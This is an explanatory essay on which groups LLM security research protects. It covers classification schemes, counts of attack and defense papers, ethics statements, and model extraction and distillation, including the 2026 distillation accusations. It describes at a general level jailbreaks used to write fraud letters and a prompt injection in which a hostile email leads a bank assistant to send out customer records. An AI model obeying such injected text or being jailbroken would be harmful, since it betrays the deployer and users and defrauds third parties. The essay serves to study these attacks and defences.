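# Whose harms published LLM security research studies

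## The four groups who can be harmed, and how to tell which one a paper studies

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to write text from very large amounts of existing text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are the best-known examples. Companies also build LLMs into search engines, customer service and office software, and some run them as agents, which act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. LLM security research studies how people can exploit these systems to do harm, and how to stop them.

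Most of the papers are attack papers or defense papers. An attack paper mainly finds, demonstrates or improves a way to exploit a weakness. A defense paper mainly proposes a way to prevent, detect or limit such exploitation. Both usually contain a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want to achieve.

LLM security papers study harms to different groups. A rival who copies a model harms the company that trained it, while a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam letters harms the people who believe the letters. A count of all LLM security papers combines these subjects. Separating them requires definitions and more than one question about each paper.

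### Developer, deployer, user and third party

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. The AI company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The bank, which built the model into a product, is the deployer. (Some papers use "owner" instead. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses it for whoever deploys an agent, grants it access and answers for its actions.) The customer who asks the chatbot about a mortgage is the user. Anyone else who is harmed is a third party, such as a pensioner who banks elsewhere and receives a fraudulent letter written with the chatbot's help, or a person who has never heard of the chatbot but whose home address was in the model's training data.

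Each of them can lose something different. The developer can lose the model through model extraction, which means copying a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its abilities without permission. The bank can lose money, records and reputation. The customer can lose savings if the chatbot passes account details to a stranger, and the pensioner can lose savings without ever opening the website.

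The four groups are roles, and one party can hold several. A bank that trained its own model would be both developer and deployer, and a person who runs an agent on a home laptop is both deployer and user. An attacker can also hold a role, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot and is therefore one of its users, though not a victim. "Third party" is a much broader group than the other three. It includes a defrauded pensioner, a person in the training data, a company whose server someone else's agent breaks into, and society at large, so a single figure for third parties can combine very different harms.

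### Three questions to ask of a paper

The named victim is the group that would suffer if the attack succeeded in the real world. Authors often identify it in the introduction, when they explain why the work matters. The measured loss is the damage that researchers score in the experiment, and it appears in the results. The party able to act is the group that can use the findings to reduce harm.

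These three questions can have different answers for the same paper. Suppose a researcher tests whether the bank's chatbot will write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. The chatbot's developer forbids this, so the researcher looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules on content or conduct. The named victim is the pensioner, a third party. But the experiment measures how often the chatbot breaks the developer's rule by writing the letter, and nobody receives a letter or loses any money. The developer can use the result to retrain the model, and the bank can use it to filter what the chatbot sends out, but the pensioner can do almost nothing with it.

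For other subjects, the answers agree more closely. In a paper on model extraction, the developer is the named victim, the experiment measures how well the copy matches the original, and the developer is the one who can tighten access. Prompt injection falls in between. It means hiding instructions in material a model reads to turn the model against the person or organisation it serves. If the bank's assistant reads incoming email, a hostile message might lead it to send customer records to an outsider. The bank and its customers are both victims, the experiment can measure whether the records were sent, and the bank can act with some help from the developer.

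A paper can also name several victims. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) is an attack paper on planting advertisements and other unwanted content in model output. It lists five types of victim, including end users, the owners of openly available models, and the platforms that distribute models or resell access to them. Model owners are included because users who unknowingly download a tampered copy may blame the original. Assigning the paper to a single group would leave out most of the harms it describes.

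The usual form of a threat model leaves out the victim, so it may not show which group a paper studies. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading academic security conferences, requires threat models in machine learning papers submitted to its 2026 event to describe the envisioned attackers, the parts of the system exposed to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper can meet all of these requirements without identifying who is harmed.

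Papers also use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell whose harms they study. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking (getting a model to violate safety policies) from prompt injection (getting it to treat an attacker's content as instructions). *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier list from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and treats jailbreaking as the "direct" form of prompt injection. Under that older usage, a count of "prompt injection papers" includes both work on defrauded strangers and work on hijacked office assistants.

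### Ten invented papers

An invented conference session of ten papers shows how much the choice of question matters. Six papers are on jailbreaks for fraud, two on prompt injection, one on personal data in training sets and one on model extraction. These proportions are not an estimate of the real literature.

| Invented papers | Named victim | Measured loss | Party able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
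| 6 on jailbreaks for fraud | Third parties (people defrauded) | Developer (its rule broken) | Developer, deployer |
| 2 on prompt injection | Deployer or user | Deployer or user | Deployer, developer |
| 1 on personal data in training sets | Third parties (people in the data) | Third parties (their data recovered) | Developer |
| 1 on model extraction | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Seven of the ten papers concern third parties and one concerns the developer if we classify them by the victim they name. Those two numbers reverse if we classify them by the loss they measure. The two papers on prompt injection fall in the same category either way. Two readers could therefore both count correctly and disagree about whether the session was mostly about protecting the public or protecting AI companies. If we count who can act, the developer appears in all ten papers, the deployer in eight,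 and third parties in none.

The two questions give different results only because of the six jailbreak papers, and a reader could dispute how those are classified. Developers write rules against fraud partly to protect people like the pensioner, so a broken rule could be treated as a rough measure of the pensioner's loss. The six papers would then belong with third parties under both questions. But a chatbot can break the rule and produce a letter that would fool nobody, so the measure is only as good as its connection to the loss. If the researchers had shown the letters to volunteers and recorded how many believed them, they would have come much closer to measuring the pensioner's loss, without changing the paper's subject or introduction.

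### How a classification scheme settles the answer in advance

The categories used to sort papers or risks determine which victims can appear in the result. In an early example, Pankajakshan and colleagues set out to show which risks matter to whom. They acknowledge that the people with a stake in LLMs include members of the public who may not know the models exist, but they analyze only the three groups they consider directly affected by security lapses: developers who fine-tune open models (adapt them with further training), developers who build applications on another company's model, and end users. Their matrix assigns each of ten OWASP risks to one or more of these groups. For example, it assigns model theft only to the fine-tuning developers and prompt injection to all three groups.

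Under that matrix, none of the ten invented papers counts as concerning third parties. The six on fraud fall under prompt injection, a category that doesn't include the pensioner among those harmed. The paper on personal data falls under disclosure of sensitive information, which the matrix assigns to the same three groups and not to the people the data describes. The scheme suits its intended readers, who are practitioners assessing their own systems, but it is not evidence that LLM attacks don't harm outsiders. Even when the scheme includes harm to individuals, it can count it as harm to someone else. In a worked example about a university's virtual assistant, the exposure of thousands of students' information is counted as a "business impact", alongside fines and lost goodwill.

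Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider range of harms in *LLM Harms*. They screened 1,986 records, kept 200 studies and sorted the harms mainly by stage, from the collection of training data through to use in hospitals and schools. One of their classes, "Societal and Systemic Harms", covers harms to society at large, such as job losses, damage to elections and unequal access to computing power. They roughly estimate that 60% of the papers deal with direct output problems such as bias and false statements, 50% with malicious use and security, 30% with effects on society and 25% with harm in particular fields of use. The shares add up to well over 100% because a paper can fall into more than one category. These figures describe research on LLM harms in general, of which security is only a part.

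A broader classification still doesn't sort papers by victim. Fraud and prompt injection are both in the misuse class, so eight of the ten invented papers would go there, including the ones about the defrauded pensioner and the hijacked bank. The paper on personal data would go in the class for harms before deployment. The paper on model extraction doesn't clearly fit anywhere, because no sub-class covers theft from a developer.

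Sorting attacks by attacker also groups together attacks that harm different people. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* classifies attackers by their access and knowledge, and lists typical attacks and defenses for each type. An attacker who can send many queries and learn from the replies may try to extract the model or probe for private data. Both attacks appear in the same row, though extracting the model harms its developer and probing for private data harms the people in the data.

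Scope rules take effect even earlier, because they determine which incidents a study includes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares OWASP's ranking of LLM weaknesses with a large collection of recorded incidents. It excludes 2,394 labelled incidents, more than a third of those labelled, as harms from AI systems that involve no LLM vulnerability, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. Much of this exclusion is clearly right, since a facial recognition system is not a language model. But the rule also removes incidents that describe "a societal effect rather than a technical weakness", and people outside the system are the most likely to feel such effects.

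*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that building a benchmark, a shared set of test cases with a scoring rule, also means deciding in advance which harms, attack types and contexts it covers. Automated attackers then search that fixed set more thoroughly than people can, but they cannot detect what is missing from it. The paper uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the resulting difference between the population a threat model covers and the population a system reaches.

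Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) proposed the closest thing to a victim-based scheme in *AI Security Map*. They complain that most surveys of AI security classify only attacks and defenses. Their map has one part for damage inside an information system and another for effects on individuals and society, with links between the two. For example, an attack that extracts personal information from an LLM first breaches the system's confidentiality and then violates somebody's privacy. This makes the map useful for seeing how a single attack reaches several victims in turn. The map also includes harm that occurs without an attack on the AI, when a malicious user misuses a model that works as intended. However, it covers possible harms, and Kato and colleagues do not count how many papers study each one.

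No published study appears to have classified the whole LLM security literature by who is harmed. One study has a column for the victim, but it covers only privacy research. *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* covers 410 publications, but it is a bibliometric analysis, which means a statistical study of publication records. Any overall picture therefore has to come from partial counts made for other purposes.

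### What ethics statements add

Ethics statements look like a promising substitute, because some authors now have to write down whom their work affects. USENIX requires every submission to its 2026 security conference to include an appendix of up to one page headed "Ethical Considerations". The default is a stakeholder-based analysis, though authors may argue for another approach. They must consider everyone the research may affect, including the research team, companies and society at large, and describe how the research procedures and publication affect each. They list the harms they have reduced and those they have not, and explain why they went ahead with the work and chose to publish it. The chairs may reject a paper without review if the statement is missing or inadequate. A year earlier, USENIX had encouraged authors to consider "the full spectrum of stakeholders, not just the most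 obvious stakeholder".

Under the policy, researchers describe harm from the research, which overlaps with harm from the attack but isn't the same. For the bank's chatbot, the researcher might list the AI company whose service had to handle the tests, a student on the team who had to read unpleasant output, and the public, who will face the technique once it is published. This list is more complete than what most threat models provide, but it doesn't name a specific victim or affect what the experiment measured.

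A paper's ethics section can help show who is able to act. USENIX expects authors to state to whom they have disclosed any vulnerabilities, and researchers normally report a flaw to somebody who can fix it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on the security of agents, is more direct and says in its ethics section that the authors hope to help system designers, auditors and policymakers.

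Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, on every security topic. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them. Another 270 had a dedicated section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere. Only 159 weighed risks against benefits, while 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The team recorded ethical principles and procedures, not victims, and warns that it may have missed discussions in unfamiliar wording. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, searched papers from the same conferences for ethics-related terms and found them in 22.3% of the 2024 papers, compared with roughly 27% in the first team's manual count.

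Both counts stop before USENIX made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of submissions failed in the first cycle under that rule, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed feared that heavy regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors having an LLM write the section. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that only USENIX requires a stakeholder analysis outright.

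Happe and Cito also coded 54 papers on LLM agents for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Every paper named at least one group that would benefit from the work, and 44% named only one. The usual benefit was easing a shortage of human testers or widening access to security testing. Although 57% of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the agent, only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse. By contrast, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment and its immediate target, such as running the agent in a sealed environment. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's provider.

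## What counts of attack and defense papers show

Among the papers cited in recent surveys of AI security, more attack AI systems than defend them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The count covers all of AI security, including image and speech recognition, and only a small part of it concerns LLMs. It also doesn't sort papers by victim, and one group of papers labeled "attack" presents tools that protect people.

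### How the count works

Zhang started from 16 systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers, a type of survey that security conferences publish to organize a fairly mature line of research. Zhang then labeled each paper in their bibliographies by its main contribution, using roughly the definitions of attack and defense papers given earlier. The totals exclude surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution, which Zhang labeled "other". Most labels are based on the paper's title and the SoK paper's description of it, with the abstract as a fallback. Several SoK papers can cite the same work, so Zhang matched titles to remove duplicates.

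The imbalance depends heavily on where the papers appeared. Subtracting the security and AI venues from the totals gives the third row.

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack | Defense | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defense papers, from 1.95 attacks per defense at ACM CCS to 3.5 at USENIX Security. The large general AI conferences publish slightly more defenses, with 0.82 attacks per defense at NeurIPS and 0.84 at ICML. Computer vision conferences, which also count as AI venues, are the most lopsided toward attacks. ECCV has 17 attacks per defense, though that ratio probably rests on very few defense papers. Zhang suggests that each research community has its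 own norms about what deserves publication. The communities also study different systems, so the venue figures can't separate a preference for attacks from a difference in subject.

In a second set of surveys, from outside the SoK format, 15 gave a usable ratio of attack papers to defense papers. The ratios range from 0.31 to 5.13, with a mean of 2.15. The mean overstates the imbalance, because a survey with five attacks per defense raises it far more than a survey with five defenses per attack lowers it. Together, the 15 surveys cover 627 attack papers and 374 defense papers, or 1.68 to 1, though some papers are probably counted twice.

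### How much the choice of surveys matters

Twelve of the 16 SoK papers cite more attacks than defenses, according to Zhang's table (the count in the text is 11). Zhang points out that the most attack-heavy papers mostly cover a particular kind of attack, and most of the defense-heavy ones cover a particular kind of defense. A survey on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a system but not look inside it, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. A survey on certified robustness, which means mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers.

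These two surveys have a large effect on the result. Before deduplication, the 16 bibliographies contain 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the survey on black-box attacks would lower the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the one on certified robustness instead would raise it to 1.92. A slightly different selection of SoK papers could therefore have produced near parity or almost two attack papers for every defense paper.

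Zhang acknowledges that citations show how survey authors represent a field, which may differ from what the field produces. Citations also lag behind the field, because surveys take time to write and miss recent papers. In this collection the gap between attacks and defenses opens around 2016, is widest in 2021 and seems to narrow after 2022, but the narrowing is probably an artifact of this lag. The lag is a particular problem for LLMs, because research on them grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Only two of the 16 SoK papers are about LLMs. One, on membership inference (working out whether a given text was in the training data), cites 43 attacks and 8 defenses, while the other, on safeguards against jailbreaks, cites 35 attacks and 58 defenses. Zhang also doesn't report checking how often a second reader would choose the same labels.

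*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a newer count of research in a related field, robots and other machines that run on LLMs or similar models. It collected 58 attack records and 61 defense records and graded each by how closely it fits the subject. The totals are close only because they include the looser fits. The core records comprise 50 attacks and 36 defenses. Another 22 defenses come from neighboring work, such as autonomous driving, or could transfer to these machines. Liu and colleagues also warn that the number of papers on a weakness measures researchers' attention, not how likely an attack is in practice.

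### Is the imbalance a problem?

Zhang argues that the field rewards breaking systems more than fixing them. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, but a defense has to hold up against many attacks, on many models, without making the system slower or less useful. Universities can also demonstrate a weakness in a laboratory more easily than they can redesign hardware or change a product that millions of people use.

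Companies can make such changes, but they have little reason to publish them. One of the SoK papers, on copying models from phones and other devices, found no known industry defense for several of the threats it covers, but Zhang notes that the defenses may just be secret. If so, a count of published papers understates how well developers and deployers protect themselves, and how well users and third parties are protected where they depend on the same defenses.

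One reply is that attacks have to come first, because nobody can defend a system well without knowing how it fails, and early defenses may be weak or give false confidence. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for older ones such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), where researchers have spent years cataloguing attacks. Zhang also argues that if attacks were only an early stage, the gap between attack and defense papers should have narrowed as the field grew, but it widened. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap is a difference in the number of papers, which grows with the field even if the ratio stays the same.

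Another reply is that plenty of defenses already exist and the main obstacle is deployment. Organizations may not use them because they add cost or delay, reduce a model's quality or require new hardware. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang still calls for more published defense research, because private fixes don't add to public knowledge that others can test. Deployment also matters for victims, since a published defense protects nobody until someone who can deploy it does so.

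### When the "attacker" is the person at risk

One of the 16 SoK papers, *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), is about tools that help people avoid facial recognition. It describes these tools as a response to companies like Clearview AI, which took more than three billion photos from the web and built a system that could identify people without their knowledge or consent. Zhang labels 48 of the papers in the paper's bibliography as attacks and 13 as defenses.

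Wenger and colleagues use the ordinary form of a threat model, in which the person avoiding recognition "takes the role of an attacker" and the recognition system is the target. An experiment succeeds when the system fails to identify the person. Zhang counts tools for avoiding recognition as attacks because they rely on methods designed to evade or defeat such systems. This is consistent because the labels describe technique, but they are backwards as a guide to who gets hurt. The named victim is a person whom a camera or search engine identifies against their will, while the experiments measure the loss to the recognition system. A "defense" in this literature protects that system and leaves the person exposed to identification.

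Facial recognition is also unusual in that third parties can often act for themselves. Many of the tools are meant for an individual to use alone, although some need help from a photo-sharing platform or many other people.

Counting all 48 papers as defenses would change Zhang's totals to 596 attacks and 566 defenses, or 1.05 to 1. If the 13 "defenses" were also counted as attacks, the totals would be 609 and 553, or 1.10 to 1. Both figures are rough. Wenger and colleagues list only 34 entries in their table of tools, so the 48 probably include general research on fooling image recognition that protects nobody in particular. Other SoK papers may cite some of the same work as plain attacks, and because duplicates were removed, each paper is counted only once, so it is unclear which label it should carry. Attacks still outnumber defenses in both cases, but their lead of 126 papers shrinks by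 more than half.

Relabelling is itself debatable. Police use facial recognition to identify suspects, and a tool that hides a protester can also hide a burglar. Some tools make the system mistake the wearer for someone else, who may then face the consequences.

The attack and defense labels don't show who is harmed in other subjects either, even where nobody would dispute the labels. In the five SoK papers on leaks of training data, which harm the people in the data, attacks outnumber defenses by a little over two to one. The ratio is also a little over two to one in the two SoK papers on copied models, which harm developers. The defense count combines 31 papers on differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person, with papers on safeguards against jailbreaks, which enforce a developer's rules.

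### Earlier counts

A count from the first year after ChatGPT's release comes closer to separating papers by who is harmed. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) sorted 281 papers into "the good", "the bad" and "the ugly". The 83 good papers use LLMs to improve security, for example by finding bugs in software. The 54 bad papers use LLMs to carry out attacks, and the 144 ugly papers study weaknesses in LLMs themselves and possible defenses.

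The 54 papers on attacking others with LLMs are the closest this survey comes to a count of harm to outsiders. Yao and colleagues class 32 of them as "user-level" attacks, such as misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information). The "user" here is the person deceived, who may never have used a chatbot and would then be a third party. The other 22 papers deal with malware, networks and hardware. The survey includes almost three times as many papers (144) on weaknesses in LLMs. But the boundary between the two groups is blurred, because a jailbreak for scam letters exploits a weakness in a model to harm a stranger. The 144 papers also can't be divided further by victim, since they range from extracting personal data to prompt injection.

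"LLM security" can refer to research on protecting LLMs or to research that uses LLMs for security work. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It lists 38 on the security and safety of LLMs and 33 that use LLMs for tasks such as finding and repairing software flaws. Counting both groups gives nearly twice as many papers as counting only those in which the LLM is at risk.

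Another survey, *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), counts papers by the group of people who are the source of the danger. It reviewed 238 papers on the data, software, models and services that go into an LLM product. It found 134 papers on risks from "consumers", who build on other people's models and tools, 113 on risks from users, 91 on risks from those who contribute code, data or models, and 4 on risks from administrators. (A paper can appear under several groups.) The 113 papers on users treat them as people who might steal a model, break its rules or feed it false information, so that count doesn't measure how well users are protected.

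In the same survey, Huang and colleagues count 91 papers on privacy risks, but their definition covers stolen models and leaked source code as well as personal information. The figure therefore combines harm to companies with harm to the people whose data a model holds.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked whether the attackers in research papers resemble those that real systems face. They compared the six most studied attacks on AI with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attacks were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had too much access. For example, 13 of 16 papers on poisoning (tampering with training data) assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of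 their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. The mid-2023 survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about LLM products.

These results concern how an attacker gets in. Grosse and colleagues describe the attacker's goal in the usual way, as damage to a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality. Confidentiality covers both the model and its training data, so this scheme too groups theft from a developer with harm to people whose information is in the data.

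Studies of computer security research as a whole don't fill the gap. *Who is security and privacy research for?* (Mathew, 2022), a master's thesis, examined 907 papers from two conferences between 2015 and 2021, using information such as where authors worked, where they were based and whether they had studied users. Western countries produced a disproportionate share of the papers, and Mathew infers from these locations that the research probably serves people there better than people elsewhere. Nearly all of the period predates LLM chatbots. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) sorted over 13,000 papers from 1980 to 2023 by topic, and states that it did not set out to find the field's blind spots.

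### What topic labels can reveal

Larger and more recent counts sort LLM papers by topic. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLLMs: A Data-Driven Survey of Evolving Research on Limitations of Large Language Models*, began with almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 14,648 that discuss the limitations of LLMs in some depth, and tested the model's judgment against human ratings of 445 papers. They then used software to group the 14,648 papers by topic.

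On the preprint server arXiv, the share of LLM papers on security risks rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2024, while the share on privacy risks rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. The share on bias and fairness rose from 3.7% to 4.3%, but among papers on LLM limitations it fell from a peak near 25% to about 13%.

Of these labels, "privacy risks" is the most informative about victims. Kostikova and colleagues use it for leaks of sensitive training data, which mainly harm the people in the data, though a company's confidential files can leak too. "Bias and fairness" also covers harm to people, but usually from a model's unfair treatment rather than from an attacker. "Security risks," the fastest-growing of the three topics, is the least informative because it covers jailbreaks, manipulated inputs and backdoors (hidden behaviors planted in a model), which could harm any of the four groups.

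Whether privacy appears as a separate topic depends on the grouping method. Kostikova and colleagues used two, and the figures above come from the one that lets a paper belong to several topics. The other gives each paper a single topic and merges privacy into security, which then makes up 15.9% of the arXiv papers on limitations. Papers about the people in the data are still in the collection, but those results don't count them separately.

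*Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, the bibliometric study of 410 publications, reaches a compatible result with keywords. Jailbreaks and other adversarial threats are central to its keyword map, while data leakage and membership inference form a technically rich niche. In this kind of map, a theme is central when its keywords often occur alongside those of other themes, so a central theme is not necessarily the most common. The result suggests that harm to people whose information is in the data has a specialized literature, but it doesn't show whether the jailbreak papers are about harm to third parties, such as fraud, or harm to companies, such as embarrassment.

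Counts of AI safety research, which overlaps with security, have the same limits. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. This group includes both attacks and defenses and isn't divided by victim. The same study suggests that research on some harms to outsiders appears at other conferences. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, whereas papers at FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted to AI ethics and fairness, are spread across governance, accountability and public participation.

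Sorting papers by type of harm gives a better idea of who is affected. *Brainrot* (2026) did this for safety papers at leading AI conferences and found the most work on discrimination and hate speech and on "information hazards", a term that usually refers to leaks of sensitive information. Malicious actors were a distant third. Of about 18,000 papers on all AI topics in 2025, 10 dealt with harm to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. Those harms fall mostly on users, but they don't require an attacker, so the low count is weak evidence about how much attention security researchers give to users.

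## Copied models: harm to developers

When somebody copies a model without permission, the main victim is the company that trained it. Researchers even call the copied model the "victim". The developer still has its model, but a rival has cheaply obtained what the developer spent heavily on data, computing power and staff to build. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes attackers who replicate a commercial model's abilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. The developer may also lose its lead over competitors. It may lose control over how people use the model too, because closing a fraudster's account doesn't switch off a copy on somebody else's computers.

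### Stolen weights and distillation

Someone who breaks into a developer's systems and steals the weights has the model itself, with all its abilities. Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the answers of another (the "teacher"), which requires no break-in. The student learns some of the teacher's skills but has its own weights.

Ordinary access to an AI service is now enough to attempt to copy its model, whereas stealing technology used to require hacking into a company, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In 2025 the group saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed hackers it tracks. However, it disrupted frequent copying attempts by companies and researchers around the world, including one that used more than 100,000 prompts to target the reasoning ability of Gemini, Google's LLM. An outsider might also try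 to work out a model's weights from its behavior, but *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation*, an undated brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts this "authorized" use with "adversarial" distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. The training can be identical in both cases, so whether a paper on distillation describes an attack can depend on the terms of use, which the paper's experiments don't test.

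### How much research there is

Zhang's tables, used in the previous section, include three surveys on copied models with figures for both attacks and defenses. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and cover machine learning in general.

| Subject of the survey | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | 76 | 36 | 2.1 |
| Extraction from phones and other devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
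| Extraction through physical side channels | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |

Physical side channels are signals, such as power use, that hardware gives off while running a model. Adding the rows together would be misleading because the surveys may cite some of the same papers, and because Zhang counted only papers on the topic for the first survey but whole bibliographies for the other two.

The table shows that there was a substantial literature on harm to developers before most of the work on LLMs appeared. The table is less informative about LLMs themselves, because attacks on devices and through side channels usually require the attacker to hold the hardware or get close to it, and the largest LLMs run in data centers.

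No similar count seems to exist for LLMs alone, but the topic has its own survey and benchmark. The survey of "model extraction", by Zhao and colleagues, covers copying a model's abilities, which harms the developer, but also recovering its training data, which harms the people in the data, and stealing the instructions that a business deploying the model has written for it, which harms that business.

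For the benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of copying a model and ten defenses. In the main comparison of attacks, they trained a small open model on a larger model's answers to 1,000 queries. They scored the copy's accuracy on standard tests, how closely its answers resembled the original's, and how much it repeated itself. No copying method scored best on all three measures. Several defenses worked against one method but had little effect on another, and using more queries didn't consistently improve the copy.

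These scores are related to the developer's loss but don't measure it. The developer could lose many customers or none to a copy that answers 60% of test questions correctly. The experiments used models that anyone can download, so no company lost anything.

Everyone who wrote the survey and the benchmark works at a US university, and two of them, Kaixiang Zhao and Yushun Dong, worked on both. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) also comes from a university, ETH Zurich. It argues that researchers have tested most defenses that alter a model's answers against only a very simple attacker. In a case study of one such defense, small changes to the attacker's assumed abilities reversed the verdict on whether the defense worked. Libon and colleagues warn that a defense with exaggerated claims could harm intellectual property protection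 more than having no defense would.

The defense papers describe the stakes in similar terms. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) refers to the intellectual property of "frontier laboratories", meaning the companies with the most advanced models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) measures success by how much its method lowers the copy's accuracy. It reports a drop of up to 61.3%, with the original model performing as well as before or better.

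Other defenses also harm users. The defense that Libon and colleagues studied reduces the student's accuracy by about 40% if the developer accepts a 20% drop in its own model's accuracy. Paying customers would also get the less accurate answers. A developer could alter only the answers it sends to suspected copiers, but Jiang points out that a query sent for distillation looks the same as a legitimate one. Some honest users would probably get the altered answers.

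### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its model Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic based the attributions mainly on its own account and network data, with some corroboration from other companies.

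In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. According to the advisory, distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and saves them time and money. It describes the damage as a loss of proprietary abilities and a threat to US technological leadership. It recommends that US companies detect suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

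The advisory says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. This error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it makes the advisory's account of R1 less reliable.

According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), China's first response came from foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who had not read the reports and credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. The commerce ministry was more combative in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The ministry also said some US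 companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms.

The two governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is wrong and how much it explains, and less about whether it happens. In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In the documents, Chinese companies and universities openly describe the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities and is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict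 using their models' output to build competitors.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that companies used American output, but not how good their models would have been without it. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip sales to China, and argues that rapid Chinese progress would look like evidence against those restrictions if nobody knew about the copying.

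### Does protecting developers also protect the public?

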